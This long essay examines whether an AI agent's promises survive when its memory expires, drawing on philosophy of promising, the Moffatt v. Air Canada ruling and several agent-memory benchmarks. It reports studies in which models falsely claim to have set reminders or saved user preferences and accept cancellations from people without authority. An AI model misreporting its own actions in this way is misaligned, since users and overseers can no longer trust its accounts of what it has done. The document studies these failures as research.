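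Under this demanding standard, an agent can't drop a goal merely because it forgot it. But the only grounds for giving up a goal are the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the assistant emails Alice the figures, the email bounces, and the assistant doesn't notice. It believes it has finished, so on Cohen and Levesque's account it is right to drop the intention, even though it still owes Alice the figures.

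*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) contrasts "fanatical" commitment, which follows the rule above, with a looser, relativised kind that an agent may also drop when some further condition holds. The assistant might intend to tidy a shared folder unless something more urgent comes up. It can then drop the plan without asking anyone. If a timer deletes the plan first, the folder stays untidy, but nobody has grounds for complaint. Once the assistant has promised Alice a tidy folder by Friday, though, it needs her agreement to stop.

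### Why forgetting does not end a promise

The case can be put as a short argument:

1. Whether a promise is in force depends on what passed between debtor and creditor and on the rules they work under. It does not depend on what either of them now remembers.
2. A promise ends when the debtor keeps or breaks it, when its condition can no longer come true, when the creditor or someone with authority releases it, or when the debtor cancels it under a rule that allows this.
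3. Forgetting is a change in the debtor's memory, and it is none of these.

So a forgotten promise remains in force until one of the listed endings occurs.

Singh explicitly assumes the opening premise, that commitments are evaluated "in the world, not in the mind of any agent". Fornara and Colombetti also make a commitment independent of an agent's mental states and internal structure, for a practical reason. A buyer's software can't inspect a seller's software, so both need a test for a broken agreement that doesn't require looking inside. Alice needs the same kind of test because she can't open the assistant's memory store.

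The list of endings needs more defence than published life cycles of commitments can give it. They leave out forgetting, but the engineers who drew them up may not have been thinking about forgetful debtors. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, for example, lists satisfaction, violation, termination and expiry, where "expired" means that the condition failed, for instance because the company called off the audit.

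The philosophy of promising gives a better reason to think that forgetting doesn't end a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, take from the philosopher David Owens the idea that the promisee, the person who receives a promise, has the power to release the promisor from it. If forgetting also ended promises, that power would mean little. An operator could cancel everything its agent had promised by shortening a timer, and Alice would have no say and probably wouldn't know. Ordinary apologies also suggest that the obligation survives forgetting. People who say "I'm so sorry, I forgot" are offering an excuse for not doing something they owed, and they would have nothing to excuse if forgetting had ended the obligation.

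Singh's scheme lets a debtor cancel a commitment when the group's policies permit it, so a company could adopt the policy that its assistant's promises lapse after 30 days. If Alice knew of the policy when she got her promise, the promise would end on day 33, because she was given a 30-day promise. But a retention setting she has never seen is not a term of anything she agreed to. Fornara and Colombetti build one automatic timer into their scheme, and it cancels only requests that nobody has accepted yet.

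An assistant that has lost every trace of Alice is still bound by its promise to send her the figures. Another objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but the assistant lacks only a reminder. The figures and Alice's email address still exist, and anyone who found the old conversation could remind the assistant in a minute. Losing the note may well affect how much blame the assistant deserves if it doesn't send them.

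In the Second Essay of his *Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche calls the breeding of "an animal that can promise" a paradoxical task, because the same animal depends on forgetting. He describes forgetfulness as an active power that keeps most of what we live through out of consciousness, and says a promise requires a memory that holds this power in check in particular cases. This is a claim about what a creature needs in order to make promises, so it doesn't by itself show that a forgotten promise still binds. But it describes the agent designer's problem fairly well, since an agent has to forget some things to avoid leaking information or relying on outdated information, and still remember enough to make credible promises.

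### A promise nobody relied on, and one both sides forgot

Suppose the assistant tells a colleague, Ben, that it will send him a list of nearby restaurants on Friday. Ben has lunch plans and doesn't think about the list again. The timer deletes the assistant's note, and Friday passes without a list. This is about as weak as a promise gets, but it didn't necessarily end when the note was deleted or the day passed.

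But Ben could still have said "don't bother", which makes sense only if the assistant still owed him the list. Someone who thinks promises bind only because people rely on them will reply that the assistant never owed Ben the list, even before the timer ran. On either view, forgetting didn't change what the assistant owed. Hardly anyone should care about Ben's list, whether or not the assistant owed it, because so little is at stake.

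A promise seems to survive even when the creditor forgets it too, although this case is less clear because nobody is left to ask for what was promised. If Alice and the assistant both forget the audited figures, and Alice comes across the old conversation in the spring, she might ask where her figures are or say she no longer needs them. She would not think she had to get a new promise first, which suggests that the old one still existed while neither of them remembered it.

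An operator also cannot treat Alice's silence as a release. Alice must tell the assistant that she releases it, and she has not done so by forgetting the promise. She may even have forgotten *because* the assistant said it would take care of the matter. Being able to forget is a large part of why people accept such promises. Most legal systems stop enforcing old claims after some years, but they use a published time limit that runs whether or not anyone remembers the claim.

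Suppose that on day 3 the assistant promises to give Alice the budget on day 60, and on day 33 the timer deletes the note. For the next 27 days the promise is still active and the assistant isn't late, so Alice has nothing to complain about. A colleague who notices the gap on day 50 can fix it without Alice ever knowing. If nobody does, the promise is broken on day 60. But it was already flawed on day 3, because the assistant promised something for day 60 when its memory lasts only 30 days.

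### Promises that are empty from the start

Tang and colleagues study promises that fail from the start rather than through forgetting. They begin with the philosopher John Searle's condition that a promise presupposes the speaker can do the thing promised. A chatbot without tools runs only when its user writes, so if it answers "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am", it has no way to send the reminder. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. One can spot an empty commitment immediately from the reply and the list of tools, without waiting to see whether the promise is broken.

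A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the act, as when an agent without email says "I'll email you the summary". It can also be empty because the agent won't be running when it needs to act, or because someone else would have to act and the agent can't ask them, as with "A colleague will call you back". Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In one, the agent falsely claims to have finished ("Reminder set", when no reminder exists). In the other, it makes a promise it could have secured with a tool it has but never calls.

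They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and sent them to models in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three had the basic tools plus one more: a scheduler, a memory store or a ticket system for reaching human staff.

Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made empty promises in 37.2% of replies and false claims in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. It mostly told users it couldn't do what they asked, and it made no false claims in its 5,860 replies across all conditions.

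The small models did worst on requests to remember something for next time, failing in 82.0% of replies when they had no tools. Even with a memory store available, they claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved a preference when they had written nothing. Qwen3.5 9B also promised to remember but saved nothing in 29.7% of the cases where saving would have let it keep the promise.

The headline failure rate of 45.9% is somewhat high. The automatic checker, GPT-6.1 Sol plus fixed rules, tended to flag replies that human annotators read as honest refusals or questions. Removing every such disagreement, without adding the failures the checker missed, lowers the rate to 31.5%. More than half of the requests came from templates, and the failure rate on real commands to voice assistants was 26.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded its own replies. These rates apply only when someone asks for later action, which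 users of 2023 and 2024 chatbots seldom did. In logs from that period, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.39 empty promises per 1,000 replies. Small models still make empty promises far too often when asked for later action, though a better model mostly avoids them.

Telling the small models plainly when they run and what they remember cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% in the setup without tools. It made no difference when a scheduler was available, because a model can be told that it will not run again and still fail to call the tool. A stricter instruction, to call the right tool now or else decline, cut failures by 40.6 points without tools, but it raised wrongful refusals by 8.8 points with a scheduler. Having the model rewrite each flagged reply cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and raised wrongful refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler. Rewriting makes the reply honest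 but does not give the user a reminder.

### When the promise outlasts the memory

Tang and colleagues treat memory as something an agent has or lacks. They don't consider how long it lasts. Their definition applies directly to expiring memory all the same, because it asks whether any course of action open to the agent would carry out the promise when it falls due. Let $D$ be the number of days from the promise until the action is due and $R$ the number of days the agent keeps its notes. If the note is the only thing connecting the agent with the promise, then the promise is empty whenever

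$$D > R$$

On day 3, the assistant promised the budget for day 60, so $D = 57$, while $R = 30$. The promise was already empty when the assistant made it, 30 days before the timer deleted anything.

The checker would miss some promises of this kind. If a user says "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time" and the agent calls its memory tool, the checker counts the promise as secured because it looks only for the call. But if the memory lasts 30 days and the user comes back after six weeks, the agent has forgotten the allergy.

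The rule has exceptions, some of which allow an agent to keep a long promise. A calendar entry, a scheduled task or a ticket in a colleague's queue can preserve the promise after the note is deleted. If the timer measures disuse, a weekly check of open promises would keep restarting it, so the note would not expire. The operator may also shorten the retention period after the agent has made a promise. The promise was still sound when made, so the fault for putting it at risk lies with whoever changed the setting without checking which promises were outstanding.

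Alice's audited figures are a mixed case because nobody knew on day 3 when the auditor would sign. If the signature had come on day 20, an assistant that reads the office mail would have seen it, found the note and sent the figures. It came on day 47. The assistant could truthfully have told Alice that it would send the figures if the auditor signed within 30 days. Its actual promise had no time limit, so the part covering later signatures was empty.

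An agent can avoid such promises only if it has information about how long its notes last. Tang and colleagues observe that developers give models descriptions of their tools but almost never tell them what persists after a turn ends. A line such as "your notes are deleted after 30 days" would be easy to add, and their results suggest it would stop some promises that can't be kept. It is more doubtful that it would also lead a model to put long-term promises in a calendar, since stating the facts plainly made little difference for models that had a scheduler.

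### Who owes what an AI has promised

All of this assumes a debtor, and a program is an odd debtor. The assistant has no money to compensate Alice, and if its provider withdraws the model next month, it won't be there to answer for its promise. The obvious alternative is that the firm that deploys an agent owes what the agent promises.

The usual authority is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's employees later said that the airline didn't allow this. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible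 for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, identifies that passage as one of the two key passages in the decision.

If the firm is the debtor, it is even harder to see how forgetting could end a promise. The memory store is then one of the firm's files, and a company that loses its order book still owes its debts. Singh's scheme fits this view. In lecture slides for *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), he notes that a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it. A firm that replaces its model or wipes the agent's memory would still owe Alice her figures.

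*Moffatt* supports less of this than people sometimes suppose. Business Law Today concedes that it isn't a court decision, and the damages were only about 650 Canadian dollars. More importantly, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing a promise. According to the law firm Lerners, that finding required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance by Moffatt, and a resulting loss. The chatbot had misdescribed an existing rule and hadn't undertaken to do anything. Ben would have no claim on this ground because he never relied on getting his restaurant list, even though the assistant promised it to him.

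The same reasoning probably applies better to promises an agent had no sound way to keep than to promises it forgot. If an agent's notes last 30 days and it offers a reminder in six months, it misleads the customer about the service when it makes the offer. If it had a sound way to keep the promise but later failed to find its note, the offer wasn't misleading when made. The customer might then have a claim in contract instead, but *Moffatt* doesn't settle that.

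When someone runs OpenClaw at home and lets it answer email, that person, rather than a firm, is the natural debtor for what it promises to friends and tradespeople. The agent also needs some authority to bind anyone. Fornara and Colombetti hold that one party cannot directly commit another without a relationship of authority between them. Putting a chatbot on the company website looks like a grant of such authority, at least for the matters a customer would expect it to handle. But a promise by the office assistant that the chief executive will come to Alice's birthday party would not bind the chief executive.

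When Tang and colleagues had the small models play a customer-support agent without tools, 27.3% of the models' promises were that a colleague or a team would do something. If the firm is bound by those promises, it has to keep promises that no employee has heard about. The agent's memory may then be the only record of them. In that case, if a timer clears the memory, the firm can't find out what it promised until the customer complains.

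### Who may release an agent from its promise

An agent can fail by forgetting a promise, by forgetting that the creditor has cancelled it, or by accepting a cancellation from someone without the authority to give one. Wei and colleagues test all three failures in a simulated office chat. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering twelve monitor arms when the supplier's quote arrives. The assistant's promise is scripted in the same words each time. Other messages follow, and then, in most versions, somebody says to drop the request. One or twenty steps later, the condition is met, and the researchers check what the assistant does.

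The speaker may be the creditor, a colleague the creditor has named to decide, another colleague, the creditor's manager or a bot. The speaker may cancel outright, hint, or report that the creditor has changed her mind. In one case the creditor cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead. Wei and colleagues say that a speaker has standing over a promise if the speaker is the creditor, someone the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises. Standing doesn't depend on rank, so the creditor's manager has none by default, while a junior colleague whom the creditor named does. Combining fifteen such situations with eight tasks, two delays, two policies and three wordings gives 1,440 episodes, of which 1,080 were for the final test.

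The policy had either no rules on cancellations or one paragraph of them. Under that paragraph, only the requester or someone the requester has named may cancel, and the assistant must check with the requester if anyone else tries. The four error columns in the table below come from runs without the paragraph. To count as accurate, the assistant must take the right action and, where a named colleague has cancelled or a true fact has made the task impossible, also send the creditor a message saying so.

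| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Dropped without asking, on the word of someone without standing | Carried out after a valid release | Carried out after a valid release, with a ledger | Accuracy with the policy | Accuracy with policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 67% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 19% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 61% | 32% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
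| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 21% | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | Not tested | 81% | Not tested |

Models dropped promises even though nothing in the design deletes them and the longest episode has only 29 steps. This is partly because the test is flawed. One of the six tasks asked for an announcement without supplying its text, so several models asked for the text, got a scripted answer that didn't contain it, and never posted. Without that task, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of dropped promises falls from 17% to zero and Qwen3.8-27B's from 31% to 20%. Llama's only falls to 57%, so Llama does forget its promises. It drops them about as often when nobody cancels as when someone without standing tries to, so its 61% in the next column is mostly due to forgetting.

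The smaller Qwen model and Gemma usually remembered the promise but not its cancellation. In a typical transcript, the model acknowledges the creditor's message ("Understood"), then carries out the cancelled promise a few turns later when its condition is met. When the creditor cancelled the promise directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs.

The larger models had the opposite problem. When a colleague without standing told them directly to drop the task, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, mostly without asking anyone. With the policy paragraph, both checked with the creditor instead. The paragraph did little to help models that forget cancellations, and GPT-6 Luna carried out released promises more often with it, in 49% of runs against 21%. Without the policy, five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who revived a request the creditor had cancelled,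 in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%.

To find out what information the models lacked, Wei and colleagues gave them some of it from the script. They first added a note that kept showing the open promise and its creditor but didn't mention any cancellation. This made most models much less likely to drop a promise on a colleague's word. But Gemma then carried out 74% of released promises, up from 53%, and GPT-6 Luna carried out 37%, up from 21%. Adding a line with the promise's current status lowered these rates to 32% and 3%.

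This is a problem for timers that treat each memory separately. If an agent stores a promise in one entry and its release in another, a disuse timer could remove the release and leave the promise. The memory store would then look just like the note that made Gemma and GPT-6 Luna worse, which listed a promise and the creditor's name but didn't show that she had cancelled it. For this purpose, losing both entries would be better than losing only the release.

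Wei and colleagues then let five of the agents keep the record themselves. This record, called the commitment ledger, lists each promise, whom it was made to, whether it is open, released, done or on hold, and who caused the last change. The agent sees the ledger after every message and updates it with a tool. With the ledger alone, four of the five agents almost stopped carrying out released promises. The fifth, Llama, recorded the releases in 97% of runs but then largely ignored its own entries.

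The ledger alone also made some things worse. Without a rule about who may cancel, when someone with no right to cancel a promise tried to do so, the agents recorded the cancellation as valid in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on it. Adding the policy paragraph fixed most of this for the stronger models. GPT-6 Luna's strict accuracy rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 points, which is within the margin of error for each. The improvement for one model is large and the pattern is consistent, but the results come from a scripted office in which only the creditor answers questions. The accuracy figures are also slightly too high, because the judge was lenient about whether a message told the creditor what had happened and why.

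The researchers wrote the ledger's first entry for the agent, so the experiment tests only whether an agent can keep a record of a promise up to date, not whether it would have created the record itself. We can't assume it would have, because Tang and colleagues' small models often reported saving something when they hadn't.

A ledger for promises that run for months would also need fields that this one lacks. Wei and colleagues' agents put the condition and any deadline into the free text of the promise, which is fine when the episode lasts 29 steps. If the due date had its own field, ordinary software could compare it with the retention period as soon as the agent wrote the entry. The software could then warn the agent, while it is still talking to Alice, that its notes won't last until day 60.

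## Acting on a promise later and staying consistent

A due date in the ledger helps only if the assistant acts when the date comes. Suppose the note about Alice survives, the ledger lists the promise to her as open, and the auditor signs on day 47. The assistant is working on an invoice when the news arrives as one line in a long email. If it files the email and carries on with the invoice, Alice is no better off than if the timer had deleted the note.

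### Remembering that something is due

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* divides it into remembering that something must be done and remembering what it is. People usually recall a fact in response to a question, but nobody asks Alice's assistant a question on day 47. It has to connect the auditor's signature with the promise without a prompt, in the middle of other work. Her promise is event-based because a signature triggers it, while the promise to deliver the budget on day 60 is time-based.

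A brain injury can leave someone unable to start a planned action at the right time but still able to carry it out when prompted. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes a patient, G.P., who never started the planned actions when the time was up, whereas healthy people did so 3.6 times on average. After a prompt from the examiner, G.P. carried out 15 actions correctly, about as many as the healthy group.

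Language models show a milder version of the same gap. For *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user mentions in passing that a cello is in the trunk of a car, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. A good assistant would then mention the cello. As a control, they ended the same conversations by asking directly where the cello was. Leading models answered such questions correctly about 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens, but their unprompted reminders became less reliable as the conversations grew. GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 73.4% of short conversations and 51.2% of those stretched to 40,000 tokens. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave it in 98.2% and 92.6%, respectively.

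Distraction did more damage than length. When the user's last message also contained an unrelated request, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in only 36.7% of the short conversations. (Nobody in these conversations had asked for a reminder, so a silent model may sometimes have judged that the user didn't want one. A promise gives an agent a much clearer reason to speak up.)

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tasks that depend on a stored fact. An agent may name the user's gym correctly when asked, yet leave a placeholder or use another gym's name when it drafts an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

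An agent that has forgotten a promise can't act on it unless something else reminds it. Exempting promises from expiry solves only part of Alice's problem, because an agent that remembers a promise may still fail to act on it at the right time.

### A week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether agents act at the right time. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study how ageing affects prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It may also pick actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys.

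The week has 81 scored tasks. Some depend on the time, such as sending an email to the library at 11:50, and others on an event in the scene. Another 15 depend on information in hidden channels, such as email or an appointment portal, which the agent sees only if it decides to look. The clock is hidden too. Seven tasks come up on one day and are due on a later one, and eleven updates cancel, reschedule or otherwise change a task after the agent has learned of it.

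Liu and Gabriel score the whole week with the F1 measure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the due actions the agent chose, $FP$ the actions it chose that were not due, and $FN$ the due actions it left out. Suppose a budget note, a rescheduled call and a check-in with a manager all fall due at one step. An agent that handles only the first two has $TP = 2$, $FP = 0$ and $FN = 1$, which gives 4/5, or 80%. An agent that sends the budget note and then takes one irrelevant action has $TP = 1$, $FP = 1$ and $FN = 2$, which gives 40%. An agent can't score well by choosing everything on the menu or by choosing almost nothing.

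Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups. The baseline was a single agent with no help. One setup added a to-do ledger, and three added a "heartbeat", a regular nudge to consider checking the hidden channels. In another, three specialist agents advised a coordinator. The last two replayed the specialists' evidence and let them vote on what to do. These two had the lowest average scores, 37.2% and 35.3%.

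| Setup | Average F1 | False positives, all models | Tasks from an earlier day done on time | Changed tasks done on time | Channel checks, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% | 106 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% | 118 |
| Heartbeat the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 130 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% | 172 |
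| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% | 203 |
| Coordinator and specialists | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% | 1,661 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best result was 65.1%, by a GPT-5.4 agent. But in the detailed results, 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat, and the best agent, GPT-5.4, scored 79.1% in that setup.

The optional heartbeat's lead is also uncertain because most of it comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the ledger averages 65.0% and the optional heartbeat 64.1%. Every score comes from one run of the same week, so a gap of a few points between setups means little.

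Agents did worst on the hidden channels. Even with a nudge every 30 minutes, they completed only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock. Unaided agents checked any channel about 13 times in the week, and in one run GPT-5.4 missed a library pickup because it never looked. More checking didn't help much. The coordinator and its specialists made 1,661 checks but completed only 5.0% of these tasks. If notice of the auditor's signature appears in a portal that the assistant has to remember to open, Alice shouldn't count on getting her figures. Ordinary software that watches the portal and starts the agent when something changes would probably be more reliable.

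The test is easier than office work in one way, because the menu lists the tasks in words at every step. An agent never has to recall what a task was and mainly has to judge whether it is due.

### Why reminders cause false alarms

The 30-minute heartbeat raised the share of clock-dependent tasks done on time from 46.4% to 60.4% but more than doubled the number of false positives, probably because each nudge makes the agent more willing to act without telling it which task is due. The heartbeat follows a fixed schedule and reveals no cues, so many nudges come when nothing needs doing. The agent then picks one from a menu of plausible tasks. The instructions also tell agents that they may act when unsure, which probably inflates the false positives in every setup.

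Keeping a memory constantly in a model's context window can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that did this with selected facts for GPT-4.1. It raised the rate of reminders on distracting messages from 36.7% to 53.9%, but it also raised the rate of needless reminders in conversations where the problem had already been resolved, from 23% to 45%. GPT-5.2 was the best model at giving due reminders when it reasoned at length, but it gave needless ones in 56% of these resolved cases.

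The trade-off between missed and needless reminders isn't inevitable, though. Letting GPT-5.2 reason raised its reminder rate on distracting messages from 64.6% to 91.6% and barely changed its rate of needless reminders. Reasoning about whether a reminder applies seems to help in a way that just seeing the fact does not.

F1 treats a needless action and a missed one as equally bad, which is rarely right in an office. Telling Alice that the audit is still under way takes a few seconds of her time, but sending her unaudited figures because a nudge arrived on day 20 could do more harm than sending the audited ones a day late.

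Unlike a nudge, a to-do ledger records what each task is waiting for. In *PM-Bench*, the agent rewrote its ledger at every step, giving each task a status and a time or cue. False positives fell from 199 to 134, and six of the eight models scored higher than they did unaided.

But agents with the ledger completed fewer of the 56 tasks set on an earlier day, 21 compared with 25 for agents without it. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the ledger's design could well explain it. The ledger held at most five items, and agents were told to keep the most urgent, so tasks for later in the week were dropped first. It also identified tasks by menu numbers, which changed every day. A ledger for promises that run for months needs room for all of them and labels that don't change.

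### Pending, ready and issued

A promise can be open for weeks without being due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Pro-Memory, a memory system that separates three states most memory systems treat as one. An intention is pending while it is still to be carried out, ready when the current situation calls for acting on it, and issued once the agent has sent out the action.

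Alice's promise is pending from day 3. If the auditor emails a draft report on day 20, the email is clearly about the promise and a search would find the note, but the promise isn't ready until the signature on day 47. Even then, it isn't issued if the assistant has an urgent payment to make first, so the system mustn't cross it off just because it decided to act.

Pro-Memory stores each intention with its goal, its condition if it has one, whether it happens once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When something new arrives, the model rereads the messages linked to the intentions that might be affected. For each one, it decides whether to act, wait or look up a missing fact, or whether the intention has been fulfilled or withdrawn. When a deadline changes, the system links the message that changed it rather than overwriting the old deadline, so the model can see both.

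On Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences on *PM-Bench* were large:

| Memory | Tasks done on time | False alarms in 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 46 |
| Ordinary search of past messages | 56.8% | 60 |
| Pro-Memory | 64.2% | 6 |

Ordinary search had much the same effect as a nudge here, increasing both the number of tasks recalled and the number of false alarms. Pro-Memory averaged an F1 of 73.2% across five models, compared with 69.5% for the best competing method, a separate memory agent that determines when to insert reminders.

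Part of that lead arose because, with two of the five models, Pro-Memory but not its rivals learned from the evaluator's feedback on each finished day before starting the next. In repeated runs on three models without this feedback, it beat the strongest rival by only 1.94 points on average. Surprisingly, discarding every pending intention as soon as a new event arrived lowered the score by only about 2 points, presumably because the menu kept restating the tasks. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's score by 8.45 points. *PM-Bench* therefore tests judging the right moment more than keeping a promise for weeks.

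Crossing off a one-time intention after issuing its action prevents the agent from repeating it. When Bei and colleagues turned this off, false alarms rose. But they acknowledge that issuing an action doesn't prove it achieved anything. If an email sent to fulfill Alice's promise bounced, the promise would still be crossed off the pending list. The entry for a promise should therefore stay open until there is some sign that the person it was made to received what was promised.

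### Contradicting earlier statements

An agent that acts on time can still let people down by contradicting itself. It might tell Alice on Monday that the figures cover the whole company and on Thursday that they leave out one branch. An agent is consistent when what it says and does fits what it has already said and agreed to. It can be inconsistent by failing to keep a promise, contradicting a fact it stated, or breaking a rule it accepted.

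Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, used interactive stories based on 100 film synopses to test consistency. In their benchmark, NCP-Bench, one model narrates and another plays a character who tries to break the story, for instance by skipping ahead or insisting on a key that nobody has found. An auditor checks each of the narrator's replies against a ledger of established facts and a list of plot commitments, such as keeping the player's character undercover until exposed. The story ends after a single confirmed contradiction, or if the narrator ignores what the player did.

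The best of the six narrators, GPT-5.2, had 42% of its stories intact after 20 turns. A steady risk of about 4% per turn would produce that result. That risk is small for one reply, but it adds up for an office assistant, which may write 20 replies in a morning. GPT-5.2 contradicted facts in 40% of its stories and broke plot commitments in 24%. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate of factual contradictions, 68%, and Kimi-K2.5 the highest rate of broken commitments, 54%.

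The player's hostility explains part of this. With GPT-4o-mini as narrator, replacing the hostile player with a cooperative one reduced broken commitments from 26% to 9% and lengthened the average story from 22 to 46 turns. But 56% of the stories still contained a factual contradiction, compared with 60% with the hostile player.

GPT-5.2 may also have lasted longest partly because it established fewer facts that it could later contradict. It got through about 10% of the plot in an average of 33 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got through 15% in 16 turns. An assistant that never says anything definite also has little to contradict.

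Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that condenses earlier steps. Broken commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but the share of stories in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers suggest that the condensed memory kept the plot's commitments but lost details of what the player had just done. If so, a memory designed to protect long-term commitments can make an agent worse at responding to a user's latest actions.

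The rates depend on the auditor, since three auditing models found broken commitments in 26%, 32% and 41% of GPT-4o-mini's stories. The bigger limitation is that plot commitments are rules set by the designers, not promises to the player, and nobody can release the narrator from them.

### What fifty sessions do to a memory

Stories with at most 100 turns can't show what happens to an agent over months. Zhu and colleagues simulated longer use by feeding ten memory systems 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens in all. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any decline had to come from what the systems stored, what they retrieved or how the model used it. Zhu and colleagues call the decline aging and divide it into four kinds:

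- Compression: the system loses facts as it writes and rewrites its memory.
- Interference: similar entries crowd out the right one, such as a cousin's library card number in place of the user's.
- Revision: the agent gives an outdated value after a change.
- Maintenance: the agent loses facts after an operation on the system, such as switching to a new model.

The test facts appeared in the first eight sessions, and the systems then answered the same questions at ten checkpoints. Answers were marked by fixed rules rather than by a language model. The table shows results for six of the ten systems after 50 sessions, with GPT-6 Luna both maintaining the memory and answering the questions.

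| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 54% |
| MemoryOS (layered store) | 0% | 85% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 8% | 35% |
| Notebook the model edits itself | 9% | 6% |
| Summary rewritten every session | 56% | 13% |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97% | 4% |

The systems that stored everything often answered with an outdated version, while those that kept rewriting a short summary lost facts that had never changed. The last system appeared excellent at handling changes, but it had lost nearly everything else. For an agent with commitments, the first failure leads it to act on cancelled promises, and the second makes it forget promises that are still open.

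The notebook did best on the two measures together, but only with a capable model. GPT-4o-mini's notebooks lost 76% of the facts. In one of them, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5, and the agent later mistook a friend's favourite cosmetics brand for the user's.

Changing the model can also cause unintended forgetting. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over memories that Haiku 4.5 had been maintaining with the last method in the table, it lost 64% of the stored facts that would otherwise have survived. The newer model was better at reading, but it cut much more when condensing. Operators should therefore check an agent's list of open promises before and after upgrading its model.

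At this length, the safest approach was often to use no memory system and keep the entire history in the context window. After 50 sessions, GPT-6 Luna answered 94% of the fact questions correctly this way and Haiku 5.5 answered 97%, but GPT-4o-mini answered only 8%. A real office's history would eventually exceed the context window, and keeping everything brings back the privacy risks that expiry is meant to reduce.

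The conversations were synthetic, and most questions asked for a name or a number. None of the facts was a promise, so the loss rates are only a rough guide to how many promises an agent would lose. An agent might keep promises more often because they sound important, or lose them more often because a summary can separate a promise's condition from its creditor.

### When an agent should let go

An agent should stay consistent with an earlier position only while that position still holds. Bei and colleagues describe a run in which the user asks for a call to an insurance desk at a set time and later cancels it. Pro-Memory drops the call, but a rival system, A-Mem, keeps the old intention and wrongly proposes the call again, which is consistent with the first instruction but ignores the cancellation. The models in Wei and colleagues' office chat that carried out promises they had been released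 from made the same mistake.

*An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* describes the last phase of a person's delayed intention as remembering that they have done it, so that they don't do it again. An agent also needs to forget finished and cancelled tasks, in the sense that they stop prompting it to act, though it can keep a record of them. In *PM-Bench*, every setup completed fewer than half of the changed tasks on time.

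An agent can't simply follow the latest message, however. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) includes some tasks in which the agent should keep earlier information and others in which it should discard it. In one, a dispatcher may use only couriers with a verified badge and relay approval. According to a later note, a temporary override makes another courier eligible, but the original rule never changed, so the agent should keep following it. In other tasks, an authoritative update replaces the old information, and the agent should drop the old version even when it keeps coming up. The agent has to judge whether the new message has the authority to change anything, just as it must when someone tries to cancel a promise.

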